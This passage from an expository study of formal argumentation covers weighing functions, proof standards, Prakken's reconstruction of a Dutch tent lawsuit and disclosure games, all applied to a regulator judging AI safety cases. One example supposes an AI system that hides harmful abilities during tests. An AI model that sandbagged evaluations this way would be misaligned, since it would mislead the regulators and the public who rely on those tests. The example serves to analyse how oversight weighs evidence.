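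The revised model also replaces the choice between a statement and its negation with an *issue* that can have several options. For example, a regulator could compare approval, approval with conditions, and refusal. An argument for one option counts against the others. The same standard applies to every option, and at most one may satisfy it. The model has only one type of premise because it handles assumptions and exceptions in other ways.

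This version allows circular chains of argument. The program evaluates the statements repeatedly until nothing changes. But Gordon and Walton's definitions of the result work only if starting with more settled statements never leads to ending with fewer, which they conjectured but had not proved.

### Where the weights come from

A weighing function still requires judgement. In the car example, someone has to choose how much safety matters compared with price. In the 2010 model, the audience supplies the weights directly, and the model provides no basis for giving an argument 0.8 rather than 0.6.

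The choice of numbers can decide the case. An audience that knows only how the arguments rank in strength could replace every weight with its square, since squaring keeps the arguments in the same order. The weights of 0.8 and 0.3 would become 0.64 and 0.09, and with the same thresholds, the statement would now meet all four standards. The preponderance standard needs only a ranking, but the two higher standards also need the sizes of the weights and the gaps between them to be meaningful.

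Prakken and Sartor keep weights in their 2011 model but use them only as shorthand for comparative judgements. On their view, an adjudicator judges directly that one argument is stronger than the other by enough to satisfy the standard, rather than measuring both and subtracting. The formula records that judgement. This avoids false precision, but the formula cannot then be used to check whether her judgement was right.

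Another approach infers the starting weights of arguments from how acceptable each one seems to people in the end. *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation* (2025) deals with systems in which every argument starts with a weight and ends with a degree of acceptability, after allowing for the arguments that attack it. For example, suppose a system calculates an argument's acceptability by dividing its starting weight by one plus the acceptability of its attacker. If a regulator judges the attacker acceptable to degree 0.5 and the argument it attacks to degree 0.4, the attacked argument must have started at $0.4 \times 1.5 = 0.6$. She can then ask whether 0.6 is a sensible weight for that argument on its own, but she cannot use it to justify her original judgement, because it was inferred from that judgement.

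In *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation*, Yu, Cai and colleagues derive the strength of arguments from weighted reasons, following an ethical theory by Tucker. This clarifies the structure of the weighing but doesn't settle how much each reason should weigh.

### Why only the strongest argument counts

Preponderance and all the stricter standards compare the single strongest argument on each side, so five objections with a weight of 0.3 each count no more than one such objection. This seems wrong if five laboratories have independently found signs of the same danger.

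Gordon and Walton replied in 2010 that adding up weights would require arguments to be independent, which they rarely are. Suppose that each of five warnings is twice as likely to appear if a system is dangerous as if it is safe. If the warnings are independent, they multiply the odds of danger by $2^5 = 32$. If all five repeat the result of one test, they multiply the odds only by 2. Always adding the weights would overcount the repeated test, while always using only the strongest argument would leave out most of the evidence when the warnings are independent.

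More evidence can weaken a conclusion. In an example of Prakken's, two witnesses agree, but they belong to a group whose members are more likely to confirm each other's statements when the statements are false. Their agreement is then a reason to believe them less. He also imagines a jogger who dislikes running in heat or in rain but enjoys running when it is both hot and raining. Prakken concludes that a combination of arguments needs its own weight, which may be higher or lower than the weights of its parts. The combination then replaces those parts, so that nobody counts the same evidence twice, and any flawed argument must be removed before the others are combined.

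The 2010 model follows these principles by letting the audience merge several arguments into one and weigh the result. The five laboratories' findings would become a single argument, perhaps with a weight of 0.8. The rule about the strongest argument does little harm if someone merges the arguments first, but an adjudicator who applies the formula to a list of separate objections will underestimate their combined weight. *Carneades as a Framework for Informal Logic* (Selinger and Koszowy, 2016) suggests changing both the model's account of the audience and its use of proof standards where several separate arguments support one conclusion.

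A simpler method counts arguments. Dung's method normally records only whether one argument defeats another. *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation* (2018) extends it so that the number of attackers also matters. In one example, two arguments attack the same step in a case for invading Syria, and the extended method can treat this as worse for the case than a single attack. Counting needs no numerical weights, but it treats two reports of one test the same as two independent tests.

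### How weak evidence adds up

In *Cumulative Arguments in Artificial Intelligence and Informal Logic*, Walton and Gordon (2017) use the revised Carneades to handle evidence that builds up gradually. Their main example comes from the ancient philosopher Carneades. A man sees a coiled object in a dark room, takes it for a snake and jumps over it. When he turns back, it has not moved, so he begins to think it is a rope. But snakes can lie still when they are cold, so he prods it with a stick. It still does not move, and he concludes that it is not a snake.

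The first Carneades system could evaluate each stage of this reasoning, but the user had to change the premises and start again at every stage. The revised system can put all the evidence into one diagram, because its weighing functions allow an argument to be partly successful. If an argument has $n$ premises and $k$ of them are acceptable, its weight depends on how the premises work together:

- A *linked* argument, which needs all its premises, weighs 1 if $k = n$ and 0 otherwise.
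- A *convergent* argument, which needs only one, weighs 1 if $k \geq 1$ and 0 otherwise.
- A *cumulative* argument weighs $k/n$.

An argument that the object is a rope might have three premises: it looks like a rope, it lay still when the man jumped over it, and it lay still when he prodded it. As he established each premise, the argument's weight would rise from one third to two thirds and then to 1.

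The fraction $k/n$ treats every premise as equally important. A developer could present ten pieces of evidence for safety, nine of them trivial, and reach a weight of 0.9 even if the only important one failed. A weighted sum like the one for choosing a car would correct this. If the important premise counted for half the total, the weight would drop to 0.5. The adjudicator would have to decide how much each premise mattered before seeing which ones failed, or at least without letting the failures influence the decision.

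### When a premise just misses its standard

In the 2007 model, premises either hold or fail, so a small difference in the evidence for one premise can greatly change the result. Suppose the strongest argument that an AI system is safe weighs 0.8. A challenger argues that the system is dangerous because it hides harmful abilities during tests. This argument would weigh 0.9 if its premise held, but the evidence for the premise is exactly balanced.

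Under the preponderance standard, the premise fails and the challenger's argument no longer counts. No other argument opposes the claim of safety, so the claim meets all four standards at the earlier thresholds. If the challenger's evidence were slightly better, the premise would hold, the challenger's argument would weigh 0.9, and the claim would not even meet the preponderance standard.

According to Gordon and colleagues, Makinson and Schlechta think that an argument with a disputed premise should keep some force because, "although not alive, [it] is not fully dead either". Gordon and colleagues reply that a standard of proof reflects a policy about who has to establish a point. If the challenger had to establish the premise and did not, there is nothing odd about ignoring the argument.

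This reply works only if the policy is good. A regulator who applied the preponderance standard to every allegation of danger would ignore a 50% chance of serious harm. The scintilla standard would accept the allegation, but a rumour with barely any support would then also carry the argument's full weight of 0.9. A weighing function could reduce the weight of an argument with a doubtful premise, but the reduction would have to depend on how close the premise came to meeting its standard. Walton and Gordon's functions for linked, convergent and cumulative arguments do not include this.

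### A threshold based on the costs of mistakes

In decision theory, the standard of proof depends on the harm that mistakes would do. Suppose a regulator must approve or refuse a system that is either safe or unsafe. Let $p$ be the probability that it is safe, $A$ the harm from wrongly approving an unsafe system and $R$ the harm from wrongly refusing a safe one. Assume that correct decisions do no harm.

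Approval is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)A$. Refusal is a mistake with probability $p$, so its expected cost is $pR$. Approval has the lower expected cost if

$$(1-p)A < pR.$$

Adding $pA$ to both sides gives $A < p(A+R)$, and therefore

$$p > \frac{A}{A+R}.$$

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which resembles the preponderance standard. If wrongly approving a system has a loss of 99 and wrongly refusing it has a loss of 1, the threshold is $99/100 = 0.99$. If the probability $p$ that the system is safe is 0.98, the regulator should still refuse it, because approval has an expected loss of 1.98 and refusal has an expected loss of 0.98.

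Unlike Carneades, the rule justifies the level of the standard. It also avoids a sudden change in the decision about the alleged hidden abilities. At these costs, a 50% chance that a model was dangerous would be far too high to approve it, and slightly better or worse evidence would not change that.

But the threshold of 0.99 does not translate into values for $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, because weights in Carneades are not probabilities. In the earlier example, the arguments for and against a statement weighed 0.8 and 0.3, which add up to 1.1, whereas the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1.

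### What a regulator would need to know

To apply the rule, a regulator must estimate the probability that a system is safe. For a new kind of AI system, there may be no comparable past releases to base the estimate on. The estimate also has to be precise when the possible harm is great. If a wrong approval is 999,999 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold is 0.999999, and hardly any test could distinguish that probability from 0.9999. A range of estimates is enough if it lies entirely on one side of the threshold. If experts' estimates run from 0.97 to 0.995 and the threshold is 0.99, the regulator cannot decide by the rule alone.

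The harms from a catastrophe and from a refusal have to be measured on the same scale. A catastrophe would harm many people who have no part in the dispute, while a refusal might cost the developer revenue and deprive patients of a useful medical tool. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, but the parties are likely to disagree about that too.

The rule also assumes that the regulator has to decide now, when it could instead ask for another test. Suppose a test would show for certain whether the system was safe. Without it, the best decision at $p = 0.98$ is to refuse, with an expected loss of 0.98. The test would therefore be worth almost as much as the loss from wrongly refusing a safe system. Real tests are less reliable and so worth less, but a regulator close to the threshold will often gain more from further evidence than from a finer estimate of $A$ and $R$.

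Gordon and Walton reject defining legal standards of proof as fixed probabilities, such as 0.51 for preponderance of the evidence and 0.81 for beyond reasonable doubt. They say that probability theory requires statistical knowledge, and that people argue about facts because they lack it. Someone who regards probabilities as degrees of belief could answer that an adjudicator can assign them without statistics. These probabilities would come from personal judgement, like the weights in Carneades, but they would at least have to be consistent with one another.

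### Why Prakken and Sartor prefer qualitative reasoning

Prakken and Sartor (2009) similarly argue against using probabilities on the practical ground that reliable numbers are usually unavailable, even for questions of fact. An adjudicator may be able to say that one witness is much more trustworthy than another, but not that she is right 87% of the time. Frequencies cannot settle questions about rules, such as whether an ambiguous safety framework binds the company that wrote it. The answer depends on the reasons for reading the framework one way or another.

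However, they do not exclude numbers. Most of their analysis of burdens of proof would still work if the adjudicator calculated a probability from the evidence and compared it with a numerical standard at the end of the dispute. The party with the burden would have to raise the probability above the standard, and its opponent would have to keep it below.

Such a calculation is hard to combine with legal rules. In the contract case, a single probability that a contract exists would hide that each party has different things to prove. Some presumptions also have nothing to do with what is likely. A regulator might presume that a developer's tests were unsound until the developer proved otherwise, because only the developer has the logs. Having sole access to the logs would be a reason to make the developer produce them, but not evidence that the tests were unsound. If the regulator expressed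 the presumption as a low starting probability that the tests were sound, it would be treating a rule about fairness as a fact about the tests.

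## Real lawsuits reconstructed in the models

The 500-euro contract dispute is imaginary. Prakken also tested his model on a real lawsuit by reconstructing a Dutch civil case from the 1970s about a camping tent. The case appealed to him partly because the lawyers and the judge reasoned in ordinary ways, and software that helps lawyers organise arguments would mostly have to deal with such cases. The complete files had appeared in a book for law students, so he could work from what the parties and the judge wrote.

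### A tent for 850 guilders

Van der Velde owned a large tent at a campsite and offered it for sale at 850 guilders, about 380 euros. His friend Nieborg was interested but could not afford it. Van der Velde let him use the tent anyway. Nieborg helped him paint his house, and Nieborg's wife helped Van der Velde's wife with her housework. After a while Nieborg said he and his wife had now done enough work to pay for the tent. Van der Velde was furious and demanded it back. He said he had only lent it, because Nieborg had told him that the Nieborgs had never had enough money to go on holiday.

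When Nieborg refused, Van der Velde came to the campsite with a group of people, threw Nieborg's son out of the tent and took it away. A few months later he sold it for 850 guilders to Van der Weg, whose wife paid by doing housework for Van der Velde's wife. This was the same arrangement Van der Velde denied having made with Nieborg. Nieborg sued Van der Weg to get the tent back.

Under the Dutch Civil Code of the time, anyone who possessed a movable object in good faith was its owner. That rule favoured the buyer, but it had an exception for a previous owner who had lost the object involuntarily less than three years before. To use the exception, Nieborg had to establish that he lost the tent against his will and that he owned it when he lost it. Witnesses had seen the tent being removed. His ownership depended on whether Van der Velde had sold or lent him the tent.

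### Three presumptions and a change of burden

Nieborg's solicitor tried to prove ownership without proving a sale. The argument started from the fact that Nieborg's son was occupying the tent when Van der Velde's group arrived, which showed that Nieborg held it. Three legal presumptions did the rest:

1. Someone who holds an object possesses it. In Dutch law, possessing an object means holding it as if one were its owner.
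2. Someone who possesses an object does so in good faith.
3. Someone who possesses an object in good faith owns it.

The first presumption has an exception for people who began holding the object on someone else's behalf. Prakken writes it as a rule about a person $x$, an object $y$ and a time $t$:

$$\text{Holds}(x,y,t) \;\wedge\; \sim \text{StartedHoldingForSomeoneElse}(x,y) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Possesses}(x,y,t)$$

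The symbol $\sim$ before a statement means that nobody can derive that statement, and the arrow marks a rule that further information can defeat. Under a second rule, anyone who obtained an object on loan started holding it for someone else. Proof of a loan would therefore defeat the first presumption and Nieborg's proof of ownership, which depends on it.

The buyer's solicitor also argued that the third presumption protects only the person who has the object now, so Nieborg could not apply it to the past. The district court implicitly agreed and ordered Nieborg to prove that he had owned the tent. He appealed and lost, then appealed again to the Dutch Supreme Court, which held that the presumption does apply to past possession. Nieborg now had to prove only the violent removal, and the buyer had to prove the loan.

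If the evidence for a sale and the evidence for a loan were balanced, Nieborg would have lost under the district court's ruling, but the buyer would have lost under the Supreme Court's. No new evidence had come in between the two rulings, which differed only on a point of law.

### The witnesses

Back in the district court, three witnesses confirmed the violent removal and the buyer conceded it. To prove the loan, the buyer then called Van der Velde, who ran a pub, and two of his acquaintances, a cattle trader called Gjaltema and a plasterer called van der Sluis. A loan had three legal elements: Van der Velde must have let Nieborg use the tent, free of charge, and only for a time.

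Van der Velde testified to all three. The other two said that Nieborg had told them how grateful he was to Van der Velde for the use of the tent. Van der Sluis added that, according to Nieborg, Van der Velde had no time to use it himself that summer.

Nieborg's solicitor made five attacks on this evidence:

- The work was payment. It was excessive as a mere thank-you, and Van der Velde had accepted the same kind of work as payment from the buyer.
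- Van der Velde was not sincere. He had an interest in the outcome, and he had testified that Nieborg could not afford holidays, although Nieborg had a ticket for a Rhine trip in 1974.
- Gjaltema and van der Sluis were not sincere either, since they had said the same about holidays.
- Gjaltema admitted that, when he helped put up the tent, he did not know whether it was on loan.
- Van der Velde had been angry about the quality of the painting, not about Nieborg's claim to have paid.

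Some of this evidence was weak. The witnesses had said only that Nieborg told them he couldn't afford to go on holiday, not that he never went, and what he told them may have been untrue. Nieborg produced no evidence about the quality of his painting and called no witnesses against the loan.

The judge found that the buyer had proved it. Nieborg did not appeal again, and the buyer kept the tent.

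### From a case file to 45 moves

Prakken worked through the parties' four main documents, the documents they exchanged after the witness hearings, and the final judgment. He turned each claim, question, concession, argument and ruling into a move with a target. He left out the appeals and treated the Supreme Court's division of the burden of proof as if the district court had made it at the start. He arranged the moves by what they replied to, not by date. Once, a party had answered a statement before the other side made it, because they had already discussed the case out of court.

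The table groups the moves and shows who was ahead at the end of each group.

| Moves | Content | Ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Nieborg claims the tent. The buyer asks for proof of ownership and of the violent loss, and says he bought the tent in good faith | Buyer |
| 6–9 | Nieborg asks the buyer to prove the opposite. The judge leaves both burdens with Nieborg | Buyer |
| 10–12 | Nieborg uses the three presumptions, argues that the exception for lost property prevails over the general rule, and describes the removal | Nieborg |
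| 13–17 | The buyer concedes that the son was in the tent, questions the violence, alleges a loan, and argues that the third presumption does not cover the past | Buyer |
| 18–23 | Nieborg answers the point about the past and questions the loan. The judge gives him the burden on the violence and gives the buyer the burden on the loan | Buyer |
| 24–25 | Nieborg's witnesses prove the violence, and the buyer concedes it | Nieborg |
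| 26 | The buyer's witnesses support the loan | Buyer |
| 27–32 | Nieborg makes his five attacks. The buyer answers the first, saying that the Nieborgs worked out of gratitude | Nieborg |
| 33–45 | The judge decides | Nieborg |

The logic represented most of this well, including rules with exceptions, presumptions, an argument about which rule prevails, and the moment when the buyer acquired a burden of persuasion. The only argument that did not fit was the alternative explanation of Van der Velde's anger, which reasons backwards from an event to its likely cause.

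### Why Nieborg wins in the model

The last row of the table contradicts the judgment. The buyer won the actual case, but in the model Nieborg's opening move ends with the status "in", so Nieborg wins.

The judge replaced the buyer's argument for the loan with a similar one of his own (move 33). Nieborg's five attacks on the buyer's argument also apply to the judge's, so Prakken enters them again as moves by the judge, who would have to consider and reject them. The judge raised a sixth attack himself.

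| Attack on move 33 | The judge's answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 34: the work was payment | 42: the evidence that the use was free is stronger | Out |
| 35: Van der Velde was not sincere | 39, 40: witnesses often have an interest, the law does not bar him, the other two support him, and Nieborg called no witnesses against him | Out |
| 36: Gjaltema and van der Sluis were not sincere | None | In |
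| 37: Gjaltema was not in a position to know | None | In |
| 38: Van der Velde was angry for another reason | 41: he is sincere, for the reasons in move 40 | Out |
| 43: no witness used the legal term for a loan | 44: they are not lawyers | Out |

Move 33 is out because two attacks on it are still in, and one would have been enough. The buyer's own argument for the loan is also out, because he answered only one of the five attacks on it. Nothing now supports the loan, so the first presumption stands. Nieborg therefore counts as the owner at the time of the removal, and his claim succeeds.

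This result depends on the Supreme Court's ruling. If the district court's first ruling had stood, the buyer's objection to the third presumption would have defeated Nieborg's proof of ownership, and the buyer would also have won in the model on the same record.

### Was the decision incomplete?

Prakken thinks the judge's reasoning was "clearly flawed or at least incomplete". The judge defended Van der Velde's credibility partly by pointing out that Gjaltema and van der Sluis supported him. This defence works only if those two witnesses are credible, and Nieborg had suggested throughout the case that all three were conspiring. A judge who relies on such witnesses should give the losing side some reason to believe them.

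Under Dutch law, a civil judge was largely free to decide how much weight to give the evidence, and did not have to explain why he believed a witness or answer the parties' arguments about credibility. The judgment met that standard, so the model adds a duty that the legislature had chosen not to impose.

The law does give some weight to unanswered arguments, however. According to *Evaluating Unclarity In Judicial Decisions* (2002), the Dutch Supreme Court recognises three kinds of defective justification: disregard of the parties' essential arguments, incomprehensible reasoning, and manifest errors about the facts. It is debatable whether the attacks on Gjaltema and van der Sluis were essential, and no higher court considered the question because Nieborg gave up. The model does not distinguish essential arguments from minor ones, so an unanswered attack counts as "in" even if it is weak.

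The mismatch therefore reveals a gap in the judge's stated reasons, but it is poor evidence that the wrong man got the tent. The attack on the two men's sincerity rested on the weak point about holidays, and Gjaltema's ignorance about the loan did not prevent him from reporting what Nieborg had told him. The judge could probably have answered both objections in two sentences. Prakken thought the better solicitor lost because the evidence was not good enough.

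A court handling thousands of small claims may reasonably tolerate such gaps to save time. For a regulator approving an AI model, the time saved would be trivial compared with the stakes. If a challenger had questioned the independence of two outside laboratories that the regulator relied on to confirm a developer's test results, the regulator should explain in its decision why it trusted them. The explanation could be short if the objection was weak.

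### How much depends on the modeller

The mismatch also depends on how Prakken read the judgment. The judge never explicitly answered the argument that the work was payment, but Prakken treated the finding that the use was free as an implicit answer and added move 42 to represent it. He considered doing the same for the attacks on Gjaltema and van der Sluis, since a judge who relies on witnesses presumably believes them. He decided against it because the judge had explicitly defended Van der Velde and had used the other two to do so. That is a fair reason, but if Prakken had supplied implicit answers on all three points, the buyer would have won and there would have been no mismatch.

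Even the number of unanswered attacks depends partly on Prakken's choices. Nieborg's solicitor concluded only that the statements of Gjaltema and van der Sluis were of doubtful reliability. Prakken split this conclusion into two attacks because insincerity and ignorance are different reasons to distrust a witness.

Prakken also chose to enter the judge's evidence as one argument. Van der Velde's testimony alone covered all three elements of a loan. If the judge had offered it as a separate argument, his existing replies would have answered every attack on it, and the buyer would have won. The judgment does not suggest this reading, since the judge said that he considered the three testimonies jointly. But "jointly" could mean that he needed all three, or that each made the conclusion somewhat more likely. Prakken chose the second meaning and called the choice debatable.

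Prakken's longer technical report on the case shows how often the documents left such decisions to him:

- The buyer wrote that he denied the rest of Nieborg's reply "because of lack of knowledge". Prakken entered this as a question about whether the violence took place.
- Nieborg stated once, in general terms, that he had no burden of proof. This became four separate moves.
- The buyer mentioned having heard that Nieborg had the tent on loan. Prakken took this as a concession that Nieborg's son had occupied it, and entered the concession twice because Nieborg had used the fact in two arguments.
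- The buyer confused ownership with possession in good faith and never said that Van der Velde had delivered the tent to him. Prakken corrected the first and added the second.

In *Incomplete Arguments in Legal Discourse*, an earlier study of the same files, Prakken counted 17 arguments before the witnesses appeared and found ten of them incomplete. Four lacked a statutory rule, four a rule for classifying facts under a legal concept, and two a rule of interpretation. He thought the missing premise was obvious from the context in most cases. Arguments about evidence were harder to complete, and he gave no precise count for them.

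Prakken accepts that any formal reconstruction is partly subjective and may reflect the modeller's theoretical bias, but he thinks this is harmless if the modeller makes the bias explicit. He is right when the question is whether the model *can* represent a given argument. One natural representation is enough to show that it can, even if the model's author produced it, because anyone can compare the moves with the documents. An author's reports of failure are even more credible, since an author has little reason to invent them.

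The tent case cannot show that a different analyst would build the same tree, or that the model reliably identifies the party who should win. Prakken knew the verdict before he started and had several opportunities to make the model agree with it. He did not take them, which is evidence against the suspicion that he adjusted the reconstruction to fit, but the result still depends on his choices. A better test would give the file, without the judgment, to several people who had no part in designing the model, and compare their trees. Prakken invited other researchers to model the case in their own formalisms.

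Finding the gap in the judgment did not require the dialogue game either. Prakken had already remarked in the earlier study, which did not use the game, that the judge said nothing about the attacks on the other two witnesses. The game added an exact account of what followed from that omission.

### Other cases

Hage, Leenes and Lodder also tested their own model, applying its rules to a Dutch case about post-traumatic neurosis. Leenes later used the tent files to illustrate that model and Lodder's, but did not formalise the whole case and left out the evidence phase.

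*Argumentation Structures in Legal Dossiers*, by Sombekke, van Engers and Prakken, analyses a second complete Dutch file in a similar way, but without a dialogue game. The file came from a solicitor whose client had injured his knee falling off a ladder while painting his employer's office. The Civil Code required the employer to take measures to prevent such injuries, and the parties disagreed about whether the employer had done enough and whether the employee had been reckless. The researchers diagrammed which statements supported or attacked which at seven stages, from the solicitor's first letter to the judgment. They also interviewed the solicitor.

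Much of the dispute was about precedents. The employer cited a case in which an experienced worker cut herself making sandwiches and the court did not hold her employer liable. The employee replied that he was not an experienced painter, and cited a case in which an employer had to pay after a worker fell from a ladder while changing a light bulb.

The judge found for the employer in a judgment much shorter than the parties' documents. He or she left several of their arguments unanswered and did not discuss whether the precedents applied. The judgment in the tent case had a similar gap, so a model in which every unanswered attack succeeds could easily disagree with this judgment too. Nobody has worked out whether it would, because the diagrams record attacks without calculating who wins. Sombekke and colleagues also ran into the ambiguity that troubled Prakken. The employer gave two reasons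 for calling the employee reckless, and it was unclear from the text whether refuting one of them would be enough.

They caution that one case supports no firm conclusions, although the solicitor considered it typical of its kind.

### Better for analysis than for regulation

Prakken concluded from the tent case that dialogue games are better suited to analysing disputes than to regulating them. He extended this conclusion to the Pleadings Game, the Toulmin Dialogue Game, DiaLaw and the hard-cases model of Hage, Leenes and Lodder.

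His main reason is that actual procedure looks nothing like the game's protocol. Dutch civil procedure puts few conditions on how the parties arrange their arguments, and they exchange long documents full of alternative claims and defences. The rules on whose turn it is and when the pleadings end do not depend on who is ahead. Prakken compares these lawsuits to scholarly or investigative disputes. He thinks the games could regulate face-to-face debates, or conversations between a person and a tutoring program, where each contribution is short and responds to something specific.

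The rule that each reply can have only one target also forces repetition. For an analyst, this means some tedious copying. If the rules bound the parties themselves, they would have to do the copying, and they might lose the case through an oversight. The judge's habit of replacing the winner's argument with his own also led to repetition, because all five attacks had to be stated again.

Only the part of the model that records which move answers which, and calculates what is in, passed the test. Prakken suggests that a judge could use this part after the pleadings have closed. She would identify the parties' arguments, check that each was procedurally allowed, fill in the law they had left unstated, and work out how the arguments relate. Then she would add her own arguments and see whether they produced the decision she intended to give.

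A regulator could do this with a disputed safety case without making the developer or the challenger write in a special format, because its staff would draw up the tree from ordinary documents. They would then list every unanswered attack on evidence that the draft decision relied on. The parties should see the tree before the decision, because it would contain many judgements, like Prakken's, about what the parties had meant. The tree would also be large. The tent case took 45 moves, and even the diagrams of the ladder case quickly became unwieldy, so for a long safety case the staff would probably have to cover only the few issues on which the decision depended.

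## Parties who argue to win: theorems and experiments

A party that wants to win a dispute will not always make moves that help the adjudicator. It may keep quiet about a bad test result or hide its weakest claim among fifty strong ones. Economists and computer scientists have proved theorems about how such parties behave, and experiments have measured how often judges reach the right answer after listening to them.

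### When opposed interests bring out the truth

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) shows when competition between interested parties brings all the relevant evidence to light. It assumes that the parties can withhold evidence but cannot forge it.

Suppose a regulator rates how dangerous a model is from 0 to 10 and restricts it accordingly. The developer wants a low rating and the challenger wants a high one. Both have a copy of a test report that proves the correct rating. The regulator is naive and settles on 5 if nobody shows her the report.

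- If the correct rating is 8, the challenger gains by showing her the report.
- If it is 2, the developer gains by showing it.
- If it is 5, neither gains anything, and her guess is already correct.

The decider gets the right rating every time, even though she knows nothing about the tests or the parties' motives. Her starting guess doesn't matter, because a wrong guess always hurts one of the two parties. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) states the general condition, which is that at least one party wants the decider to know the truth, whatever it is.

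A sophisticated regulator may not need the challenger. If she knows that the developer has the report and wants a low rating, she can treat silence as a sign that the rating is high. A developer with a rating of 0 will show the report. Silence then implies a rating of at least 1, so a developer with a 1 would rather show the report too. The same reasoning applies to 2, 3 and so on, until only a developer with a 10 has nothing to gain by showing it. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between the parties may be unnecessary for such a regulator, but that it is generally not enough for a naive or ill-informed one unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

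### Silence, costs and lies

To treat silence as bad news, the regulator has to know that the developer has something to hide. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, study parties who may have no evidence at all and cannot prove that they have none. In a simple case, let $\pi$ be the regulator's initial probability that a model is safe, and let $p$ be the probability that the developer has run a test that settles the question. A developer with a good result shows it, and one with a bad result pretends that it never ran the test. After silence, the probability that the model is safe is

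$$\frac{(1-p)\,\pi}{(1-p) + p\,(1-\pi)}.$$

If $\pi = 0.5$, silence lowers the probability to about 0.17 when $p = 0.8$, but only to 0.44 when $p = 0.2$. Concealing a bad result therefore hurts a developer's case less in an industry that seldom tests its models. A burden of production would remove this advantage, because a silent developer would lose the issue whatever the reason for its silence.

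Disclosure can also cost a company money, because it may have to pay lawyers to sort its documents or reveal trade secrets to its competitors. When it does, adding a second party can leave the regulator worse informed, even if the two parties want opposite things. A developer that stays silent about a moderately good result expects the regulator to think worse of its model than the evidence warrants, and it pays to disclose the result only to correct this. If a well-informed challenger will also present evidence, the developer expects that evidence to partly correct the regulator's view anyway. The developer then gains less from disclosing, so it discloses less. The challenger has the same incentive to disclose less, and together these reductions can outweigh the benefit of a second source.

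The effect reverses if concealment costs more than disclosure. Fines can make concealment costly, as when the US road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. With penalties like this, each party discloses more when the other does, and Kartik and colleagues find that an extra party always helps the decider. A regulator who invites challengers should therefore also punish concealment. Just lowering the cost of disclosure might not help, because with two parties, a reduction that leaves the cost above zero can make the regulator worse off.

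The outcome also depends on what each party can disclose. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two drug companies each decide whether to publish evidence about how well their own drug works. Half the customers will buy whichever drug seems better, and the other half will buy only a drug that probably works well. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well. The table shows each company's share of customers, with company 1 first.

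| | Company 2 stays silent | Company 2 publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 stays silent | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| Company 1 publishes | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.34 |

Each company does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, so neither publishes, although both would sell more if both did. If each company could also publish evidence about its rival's drug, it would want to, and all the evidence could come out. The public may therefore learn little from competition between AI developers who report only on their own models. A challenger who can test the developer's model is much better placed to bring out the evidence.

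*Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) drops the assumption that nobody can lie. Two fully informed parties with conflicting interests can misreport what they know, with a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. In theory, the decider can still learn everything she needs, but only if she interprets their reports in ways Vaccari considers unreasonable. Under more sensible interpretations, she learns only part of it.

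### How the rules of a short debate affect the verdict

A hearing has limited time, so even honest parties cannot present everything. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) looked for the rules that produce the fewest wrong verdicts under this limit.

Their model fits a dispute about five safety tests. Each test favours either release or refusal, and the regulator wants to follow the majority. Both parties know all five results, but the regulator knows none. She has time to hear only two, and each party can cite only true results that favour its side. There are $2^5 = 32$ possible combinations of results.

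| Who speaks | When the developer wins | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer | It shows any two favourable results | 10 |
| Only the developer | It shows two favourable results from tests 1 to 3, or both 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Both at once, with one result each | Under the best possible rule | 5 |
| The developer, then the challenger, with one result each | Under the best possible rule | 3 |

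The second rule works better than the first because a developer with three favourable results always has two in the same group, so it never loses when it should win. It wins wrongly only if exactly two results favour it and both are in the same group.

When the challenger answers the developer, one of the best rules is as follows.

| The developer cites test | The challenger wins only by citing test |
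|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Suppose that only tests 1 and 2 favour release. The developer cites test 1, and the challenger loses because none of his three unfavourable results is the one he needs. This is one of the three wrong verdicts. The others occur when only tests 3 and 4 favour release, and when only tests 1, 3 and 5 do.

Under this rule, neither test 1 nor test 3 counts as an answer to the other, even though the tests are independent and equally informative. The reason is that a challenger who answers test 1 with test 3 reveals that he could not cite test 2, so test 2 must have favoured the developer. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule treats some pair of arguments in this way. Prakken's calculation of what is in and out does not use this kind of information, because its result does not depend on which other replies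 a party passed over.

People seem to draw similar inferences. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine a debate about which of two television channels was better. The opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and the students could answer with an equally good report on either Wednesday's or Thursday's programmes. About 69% thought Wednesday was the stronger reply.

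If the parties may make claims without proving them, a debate can avoid mistakes entirely. The developer names three tests that it says were favourable, and the challenger wins if and only if he proves that one of them was not. If at least three tests were favourable, the developer can name three of those and win. Otherwise, at least one of its claims is false, and the challenger can prove it. The regulator checks at most one result. A safety case with a challenger might work in much the same way, but the challenger must know all the results. If he can see only two of the five, the developer can win by making false claims about the other three.

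### How hard it is to choose an argument

A party to a real dispute may have dozens of interacting arguments, and choosing among them can be difficult. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* repeats an example in which a prosecutor has found a murder suspect's identity card near the body. The suspect says that somebody stole it. When accused of being at the scene, he adds that he was at a certain facility at the time. The prosecutor replies that nobody can enter the facility without an identity card, so the suspect's alibi means the card cannot have been stolen.

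A developer could make the same mistake. It might argue that its model is safe because tests found no dangerous abilities, and add that it trained the model to refuse questions about toxins, using thousands of examples that included full answers. The challenger may have evidence that users can extract such answers from a model trained on them, but may not have known that this model was. By adding the second argument, the developer gives the challenger that missing fact and weakens its own position.

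Saying too little can also be a mistake. If the challenger can argue that the test equipment was faulty, the developer does better to present the maintenance records with the test results, to block the objection in advance. No simple policy, such as always saying as little as possible, works in every case.

A party with $n$ private arguments can choose among $2^n$ selections of them, which is more than a billion when $n$ is 30. Checking whether a given selection would put the party ahead is quick, but no known method finds such a selection quickly in every case. This holds even though the party only has to get ahead for the current turn and doesn't have to predict the other side's next argument.

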